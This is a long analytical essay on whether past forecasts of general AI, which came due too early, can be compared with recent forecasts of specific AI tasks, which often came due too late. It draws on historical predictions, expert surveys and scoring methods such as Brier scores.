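# Forecasts of specific AI tasks and forecasts of general AI: whether their errors can be compared

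## The two records and the arguments built on them

Researchers have been forecasting artificial intelligence for about as long as the field has existed. Some forecasts are about general AI, a machine that could do everything people can do, and others are about a single feat, such as beating the world chess champion or winning a medal at a mathematics contest. The best-known early forecasts of general AI gave dates that have passed without such a machine being built. Recently, AI has achieved many single feats years earlier than most forecasters expected.

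In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, calls this prediction clearly overoptimistic. She takes a generation to be about thirty years, so the prediction fell due around 1997. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school students. AI reached gold level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-range forecasting, had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

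Minsky expected general AI too soon, whereas the 2022 forecasters expected the medal later than it came. We need to know exactly what each was forecasting to tell whether the recent error makes up for the old one, and whether it means that today's forecasts of general AI are also too late.

### What people were forecasting

A narrow milestone is a specific task with a stated test. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists many, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and beating the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time while seeing only the screen. The survey defines a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so AI can reach a milestone before anyone demonstrates it. People also tend to stop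 counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it, which is known as the AI effect.

General AI is AI that matches people across most or all tasks, but forecasters define it more precisely in different ways. The definition with the longest survey history is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

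The same surveys ask about the full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. They call the gap surprising and do not know what accounts for it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation or be close to it. Anyone who says that researchers' date for general AI is too early or too late has to specify which of these dates they mean.

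Other definitions leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that cannot fold a shirt could meet that standard but would fall short of HLMI.

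### How to tell an early forecast from a late one

Most AI forecasts are now given as probabilities, so it takes a little work to tell whether one was too early or too late. If F(t) is the probability a forecaster gives to the event happening by year t, the forecaster's median date is the year m at which F(m) = 0.5. A group's median forecast is usually the middle one of its members' answers. Grace and colleagues instead average the respondents' probability curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%.

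If the event happens in year T, the error is m − T, which is negative for a too-early forecast and positive for a too-late one. Writers on AI often call too-early forecasts "optimistic" and too-late ones "pessimistic", where "optimistic" means only "expecting the event sooner", whether or not the forecaster wants it to happen.

The superforecasters' 2.3% fits this scheme. A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 must have a median date after 2025, so the forecast was too late. It is also stronger evidence of error than a late median alone, because about half of events should happen before a good forecaster's median date, but only about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen.

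A forecast's error can't be measured until someone rules on whether the event has happened, a ruling called the forecast's resolution. For olympiad gold this is fairly easy, because it depends on a score. The forecasting site Metaculus requires an AI system to score the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent olympiad paper, not an earlier one, according to the criteria quoted in the forum post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. General AI has no such exam, and the two questions about AGI depend on people's opinions. The 2022 tournament that asked about the olympiad also asked about AGI by 2030, which counts as achieved if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The institute's 2026 question asks whether more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists.

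### The offset argument

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a common view that the AI field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so today's projections are probably over-optimistic too. On this view, a sensible reader should expect general AI later than currently forecast. The offset argument is a reply to this view.

1. Older forecasts of AI gave dates that were too early.
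2. Recent forecasts of AI gave dates that were too late.
3. Both are errors of the same kind, namely misjudgements of how fast AI advances.
4. So the record as a whole gives no reason to move today's dates in either direction.

The two historical premises are roughly right, though each has exceptions. Some early computer scientists were less confident than Minsky. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 42% of respondents put adult-level machine intelligence more than fifty years away. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, these respondents "don't seem especially optimistic".

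*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies expected slower progress over the previous eighteen months than AI made. But the 421 people who forecast AI's 2025 results in a survey scored by Epoch AI, a research group, came close. Their median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and too high on one, a set of software-repair tasks. Prominent public predictions have often been too early, as older forecasts were. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which named dates that were too early. That list is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because it is short and its compilers pick the most prominent claims, but it does show that the tendency of recent forecasts to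 be too late has many exceptions.

The main dispute is over whether the errors are of the same kind. Minsky was writing about nearly the whole of human intellect, and the 2022 forecasters about one exam. If one builder promises a house in a year and it has no roof after ten, and another expects the kitchen tiles to take a month but lays them in a week, the buyer can't work out when the house will be ready by averaging the two errors. The forecasts also differ in form. Minsky declared himself "convinced", while the superforecasters gave a probability that left some room for surprise.

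One argument for the premise is that both groups were judging the pace of the same field, and someone who misjudges that pace may well misjudge all the field's products. This is a fair point, but it needs evidence that errors about tasks and errors about general AI have a common source, which the shared label "AI forecasts" does not provide.

### The transfer argument

The transfer argument starts from the same recent surprises, but it would move today's forecast dates earlier, while the offset argument would leave them unchanged.

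1. AI reached many narrow milestones sooner than forecasters expected.
2. Whatever brought those milestones early is also bringing general AI.
3. So current forecast dates for general AI are too late.

Milder versions of this reasoning are common. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes that AI researchers' estimates for specific tasks have historically been "too pessimistic", and partly for that reason distrusts the same researchers' dates for HLMI. Distrusting a date is weaker than calling it too late, because an unreliable forecaster could be wrong in either direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes a related argument from the 2025 survey, whose forecasters were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. The post takes their success on the benchmarks as support for that date, but qualifies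 the inference with the word "naively".

Few people now dispute that many milestones came early. They disagree about whether the same causes are bringing general AI, which in practice depends on whether a benchmark is a good proxy, meaning a measurable task that can stand in for a broader ability. Epoch AI names two forecasters who disagree about this. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Two such people could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about general AI, because one thinks the scores track progress towards it much better than the other does.

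How much an early milestone should change a forecast of general AI depends on the reasons for the forecast. Suppose one forecaster chose 2047 because olympiad mathematics looked twenty years off. The 2025 medal removes a reason for that date, so the forecaster should revise it. Suppose another expected the medal promptly and chose 2047 because of robotics, or because long, messy projects looked much harder than exams. This forecaster has very little reason to revise the date. The transfer argument is therefore sound for the first kind of forecaster and weak for the second, and the published medians combine forecasts from both.

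Young researchers in early AI believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but general AI did not follow. The failure of chess as a proxy for general ability does not show that other tasks are bad proxies, and today's systems handle a far wider range of tasks than a chess computer. Still, each claim that a task is linked to general ability needs its own argument.

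The offset and transfer arguments cannot both be right, since one implies no correction and the other implies an earlier date. Both assume that errors in task forecasts are evidence about general AI, and both fail without that assumption. Even a reader who accepts it still has to decide how much the failed forecasts of the 1960s should count today.

### Four groups of forecasts

It helps to sort forecasts by when people made them and by what they were about.

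| | Narrow target | General target |
|---|---|---|
| **Older (1950s to 1970s)** | Too early in the famous case: a computer chess champion within ten years | Too early in the famous cases: human-level machines within a generation |
| **Recent (2016 onwards)** | Often too late: olympiad gold | Mostly still open: HLMI by 2047 |

The familiar comparison uses only two of these cells, older forecasts of general AI and recent forecasts of narrow tasks, so the era and the target change together. If the errors point in opposite directions, the comparison cannot show whether this is because forecasters have grown more cautious since the 1960s or because people tend to underrate progress on single tasks and overrate progress towards general AI.

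The other two cells could help, but neither contains much evidence yet. The best-known older forecast about a narrow task is from 1957, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* points out that it took forty. Simon's error is some evidence that forecast errors depend on the era as well as the target, but this is only one forecast, and an unusually optimistic one.

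Most recent forecasts of general AI cannot be checked yet because their deadlines have not passed. The 2022 superforecasters who doubted olympiad gold also gave even odds to "advanced AI" by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and a 1% chance to AGI by 2030. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert in the 2026 panel expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The few recent forecasts of general AI that have already failed had very short deadlines, such as Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

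Some writers grade the open forecasts anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the conclusion of Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast of AGI as "twenty years too late". Since AGI has not arrived, that judgment can only rest on a newer forecast. Forecasts have changed since Cotra's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. That is well beyond winning a medal but short of HLMI, and it is also a forecast. If it proves right, Cotra's date will look much worse than it does now, but as of December 2026 nobody can measure the error.

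## Forecast dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts counts only eleven predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 in the best-known collection, leaving out one survey. The ones people still quote come mostly from Minsky, Simon and the British mathematician I. J. Good. All three gave dates that were too early, but they were not all forecasting the same thing, and some of their forecasts were more guarded than their reputation suggests.

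### Good, Minsky and Simon

Good, who named the most dates, guessed in a report on brain-like machines (Good 1959) that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", meaning it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on". He suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was nearly good enough to design a better one, so his date for a useful machine was also roughly his date for an explosion of machine intelligence.

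In 1962 he settled on 1978 as the date and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that reaching the level of a human baby after that, and then a baby Newton, would be largely a matter of expense.

By 1965, Good was forecasting a more ambitious machine, which he defined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before the century ended. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was fifteen years later than his central estimate of just over a decade before. The change of target explains little of this shift, because Good thought that whoever could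 build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

All of these dates have passed, but some misses are worse than others. "More probable than not" means only a chance above 50%, so a single miss is weak evidence against the forecaster. A miss is much stronger evidence against Good's 1959 guess, because its range was narrow. If the machine he had in mind arrives in 2030, his central date will have been 51 years too early. The hundred years he allowed for somebody to succeed end in 2059.

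Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but the forecast can hardly be scored because "may" gives no probability. In 1967 he predicted more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. But "few" allows for exceptions, and Minsky was writing about intellect, not physical work.

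Simon's best-known general forecast dates from 1960, three years after his chess prediction. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the original and found the sentence in a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work it is relatively best at. Simon expected people in 1980 to keep the jobs that required responding flexibly to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI.

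This seems right, but it is a weaker defence of the forecast than it may appear. Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still benefit from hiring one. Simon could therefore expect machines to be technically capable of any job and still expect people to have jobs. The passage does weaken any claim about cost, which is part of HLMI, because Simon evidently thought people would remain cheaper for some tasks. But his forecast that machines would be technically capable of any job by 1980 was still wrong.

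### The quotation in *Life*

In November 1970, an article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". This may be the most extreme forecast of the period, but the quotation may not be genuine. Darrach added that other researchers found the forecast a little optimistic and estimated fifteen years.

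Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotation, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". His denial is weak evidence by itself because the quotation embarrassed him, and Muehlhauser could not check what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981.

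The bigger problem is that the article is unreliable. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described a machine that could roam the moon for months, but according to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

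Someone who gets that much wrong is an unreliable source for a single sentence, so the quotation should count for very little as evidence. Leaving it out makes Minsky's error smaller, because the *Life* forecast would have expired in 1978, about two decades before the one he signed in 1967. The signed forecast was also too early, so the direction of his error stays the same.

### What other computer scientists expected

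Some prominent scientists of the time were much more cautious. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers would work together for a period that might last ten years or five hundred before machines could do the thinking alone. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser, who quotes both, suspects that many early researchers were sceptical but had less reason than the enthusiasts to write about it.

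The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published the following year. Of those who said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

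Sixty-three people answered the poll on human-level AI that Michie reported, compared with only eleven other forecasts from before 1980. According to AI Impacts, the median choice was fifty years, or 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up. Nobody appears to have asked them how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie wrote almost nothing about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

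In 2015, AI Impacts wrote that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year mark has since passed, so nearly six in ten of the respondents expected human-level AI too soon, and the other answers are still open. These scientists were clearly more cautious than Good or Minsky.

We should expect public statements to give earlier dates than surveys, because people who think AI is close are more likely to join the field and short-range predictions are more likely to get into print. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that relying on public statements makes the median forecast earlier by less than a decade, and that relying on groups selected for optimism makes it earlier by about two decades. Even a bias of that size would not explain the 1972 result, which came from a survey and was still mostly too early.

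### The collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date where a source reported several. If a forecast was only for AI somewhat below or well above human level, he used its date unchanged. The dates therefore refer to different levels of AI, though he thought the cases above and below human level were few and roughly balanced.

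Armstrong and Sotala's results gave some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, and found little evidence for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

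The cluster holds only about a third of the predictions, and the experts often differed from one another by fifty years. Even if forecasters in different decades give the same horizon, that doesn't by itself make a particular forecast wrong. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 had failed by 1980, but one made in 2012 could still come true by 2032.

Armstrong and Sotala's other well-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts predict similar dates, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. It apparently recorded whether the forecast relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Good and several other forecasters appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error.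 By then, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

Armstrong sorted the more recent predictions by the forecaster's field, and Grace published the result. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of predictions by futurists. The share was 27% for other AI researchers, and nearly as many of their predictions were more than 75 years out. The data are sparse, but "always twenty years away" seems to describe the predictions of people drawn to general AI better than those of AI researchers at large.

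Muehlhauser's more basic objection is that the collection contains few independent sources. He found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who read and argue with one another tend to make the same mistakes, so the 65 forecasts may provide no more evidence than a far smaller number of independent ones.

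The search was probably biased too. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, assembled the collection. MIRI had created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser thinks people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. Grace also found Darrach's name in the data, so the disputed *Life* forecast is probably one of the 95.

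### The boom of the 1980s

Muehlhauser argues that AI forecasts in the 1980s were mostly not about human-level machines. In a popular account of AI's history, researchers promised such machines in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and failed both times. If that account were right, there would be two rounds of too-early general forecasts to compare with the recent too-late ones.

The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Most of the excitement, though, concerned expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow job, and people could invest in these without believing in human-level AI. One such system, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

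Published forecasts fit this account. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collection has only three individual predictions of anything like HLMI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's, and none has much to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also trying to calm the excitement. They introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion to warn of what would follow if expectations ran too high.

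A 1982 article in *Fortune* is some evidence against Muehlhauser's reading. It opened with the question of whether the field was on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but most of it was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Muehlhauser's reading still seems the better one. The disappointments of the 1980s were mainly about narrow products, so counting them as a second failure to deliver general AI makes the record of premature forecasts of general AI look longer than it is.

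### Modern surveys

Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on human-level AI between the 1972 poll and 2005. About a dozen followed over the next fifteen years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) summarise the main ones in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, including a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and report their own from 2018. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the results of the largest early survey of machine-learning researchers, from 2016. The table lists these surveys alongside the 2023 survey whose dates appeared earlier, which was run by much the same team as the 2016 one.

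| Survey | What respondents were dating | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Full automation of labour | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI systems that together do 90% of paid tasks as well as a typical person | 2043 |
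| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same, for 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. In the 2018 survey, raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% added 25 years to the forecast. That makes sense if the last few tasks are the hardest, so a date for "most" human work is a poor guide to the date for all of it.

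Forecast dates also depend on who is surveyed. More than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's answers came from groups interested in artificial general intelligence, who gave the earliest dates. In 2018, attendees at a conference on human-level AI also expected it sooner than attendees at two mainstream conferences did. Among the 2016 respondents, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America.

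The 2016 survey's main estimate for HLMI is 45 years, but some accounts give 40. The 45 is when the average of respondents' probability curves, which Grace and colleagues use, reaches 50%. This can differ from the middle respondent's own median date. Suppose three people spread their probability evenly over the next 60, 80 and 400 years. Their median dates are 30, 40 and 200 years away, so the middle one is 40, but their averaged curve reaches 50% only after about 47 years. Comparisons between surveys therefore need to use the same statistic.

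The wording of the questions alone seems to account for the 77-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. In 2016 the averaged curves gave 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. Both figures came from the same method, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap. Most respondents answered the HLMI question, while a subset answered the one about occupations, so no individual had to hold both views.

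The gap reappeared when the team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, and the 2023 dates were again decades apart. If machines met both definitions in 2035, the 2016 forecast of HLMI would be 26 years too late and the 2016 forecast of full automation 103 years too late, although researchers from the same population made both at the same time. Because the error depends so heavily on wording, it is hard to treat it as a measure of how well researchers understand the pace of AI.

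The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. If researchers were responding to it, then a surprise about specific tasks changed their general forecasts, which is roughly the kind of update the transfer argument supports.

### Which dates have passed

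The expired general forecasts include all of Good's central dates, Simon's forecast for 1980, Minsky's forecast of "within a generation" and most of the answers from 1972. All were too early, as any general forecast that has expired so far must be. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 is the clearest recent addition from a company leader. It was also too early, though the error is still small.

Some dates in modern forecasts have passed. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025. It did not arrive, an outcome they had given a 90% chance, so that part of their forecast has held up. The median respondent in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey expected AI to be capable of 40% of paid tasks by 2023, but without an agreed list of tasks nobody can say whether that forecast was right.

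Nobody can yet score the rest, which include every 50% date in the table, the 2026 expert panel's dates, and most current estimates by individuals, including Lifland's and Erdil's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the people Kruel interviewed, gives an earlier date. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), he puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. By minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, which excludes physical work.

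Legg's forecast will be one of the first of these that can be checked. If no such system exists at the start of 2028, he will have given that outcome a 35% chance, which is a mild error. If one does exist, the survey forecasts for HLMI and full automation could still be unresolved, since both require machines that can also do the physical jobs.

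## Forecast dates for specific tasks

Forecasts about single tasks are easier to score than forecasts of general AI, because most of the tasks have a test and many of the dates have passed. The most famous early task forecasts gave dates that were too soon, as did Good's and Minsky's forecasts of general AI.

### Simon's predictions of 1957

In a 1957 talk written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, Herbert Simon told operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the talk's four predictions. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer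 programs or of "qualitative statements".

Simon had little evidence on which to base his forecasts. He reported that several programs could handle "the rudiments of chess", that one played a fair game of checkers, and that one he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw could find proofs of theorems. He also warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov came thirty years after Simon's deadline. *ComputerChess History*, written when Kasparov's defeat still seemed a few years off, attributes the error to gross underestimates of the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modeling it. The theorem also came decades late. The other two predictions are hard to date, because people can disagree about which music has aesthetic value and what form a psychological theory takes.

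In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. Computers took four times as long to become chess champions as his deadline allowed, so perhaps he meant only that they did eventually succeed.

All four predictions came from one talk by two optimists, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Machine translation offers some independent evidence that work on narrow tasks could also disappoint its backers, though it gives us no dated forecast to score. In 1966, according to a history that Muehlhauser cites, an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and none in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

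### The 2016 survey

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that produced the 2061 date for HLMI also covered 32 narrow tasks. One version of the question asked how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Another asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the two versions could differ considerably. For writing a top-forty song, the median answer to the first version was a 50% chance within ten years, while the median answer to the second was 27.5% for the same period.

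The size of a forecast's error also depends on how the survey answers are combined. Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probability curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%: 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* instead uses the median answer, which is 2023 for the essays. Alexander judges that AI could write such essays in 2023, which makes the median forecast exactly right and the averaged one three years too late.

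Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Under the survey's definition, a task was "feasible" if labs could do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. The forecasts implied that AI would have done about nine of the tasks, and he judged that it had done ten. Some of his judgments were debatable, and his 90% range for the number done was seven to fifteen.

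He also worked out a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability p given to each event and the result o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Making every forecast horizon 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened their score to 0.26 or 0.27.

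A large uniform shift in either direction would have made the forecasts less accurate, which is evidence against the view that AI researchers' forecasts in 2016 were generally too late or too early. The test is coarse, though, because Levermore rounded probabilities down. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% at the 5.5-year cut-off. When he made the horizons 1.2 times longer, the score worsened to 0.25, compared with 0.21 when he made them 1.2 times shorter. Some of that difference probably comes from the rounding, since lengthening a five-year horizon to six years moves it past the cut-off and turns a 50% forecast into a 10% one. The difference therefore may not mean that the forecasts were already a little late.

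Alexander compared the median dates with the outcomes and found that six were too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

His count is debatable too. A strict reading of his table gives seven or eight tasks that were late or overdue, some by a year or less. He also counts two tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as done when scoring the 2016 survey but not when scoring the next one. Correcting either point would make the 2016 forecasts look somewhat too early. As of 2023, at least, those forecasts did not show that researchers had underrated AI.

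### The 2022 survey

In summer 2022 the same team asked a new sample of researchers the same questions. Only 45 of the 740 respondents had also answered in 2016. About a year later, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done sooner than the new median dates and none that it had done later. No task could have been late yet, because the earliest of the new medians was 2024.

Eight of the nine tasks came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have come that early.

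But the nine surprises were not all independent. AI had already done at least three of the tasks when the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, yet respondents in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs and to group unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, although it had done both in 2021. AI achieved five more tasks at once when ChatGPT came out, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to be four to ten years away.

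The first three errors could be excused, since respondents might reasonably have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include tasks AI had already done. That excuse doesn't apply to the five tasks ChatGPT later did, because AI had not yet done them when people answered. But since one product accounted for all five, they are much weaker evidence than five separate surprises would be.

To explain why a similar group did so much worse six years later, Alexander suggests that respondents partly answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. In both surveys, they put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away, and hard ones about fifty. The forecast date for the median task moved three years later between the surveys. It would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to their original dates, and moved six years if they had always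 given the same number of years. On this account, the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck, because the usual numbers happened to fit what came next.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave earlier dates for several near-term tasks than researchers had in 2016. Respondents in 2022 also gave dates decades earlier for a few of the hardest tasks.

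| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
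| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

### Mathematics and physical tasks since 2023

The early scorings left out the last two rows, which contain by far the largest errors. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The best of those results would be good enough for top journals, so the 2016 median of 2066 was about forty years too late. AI that can do this can presumably also match the best students in the Putnam competition, which makes the 2051 forecast about twenty-five years too late. The 2022 respondents were much closer, about eleven years late on theorems and roughly right on the Putnam.

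Later groups also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, the median answer in a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

LEAP, the standing expert panel that later gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, answered a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures puts their median date in 2037 or 2038. That is still more than a decade late, though their question was easier because help from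 AI also counted.

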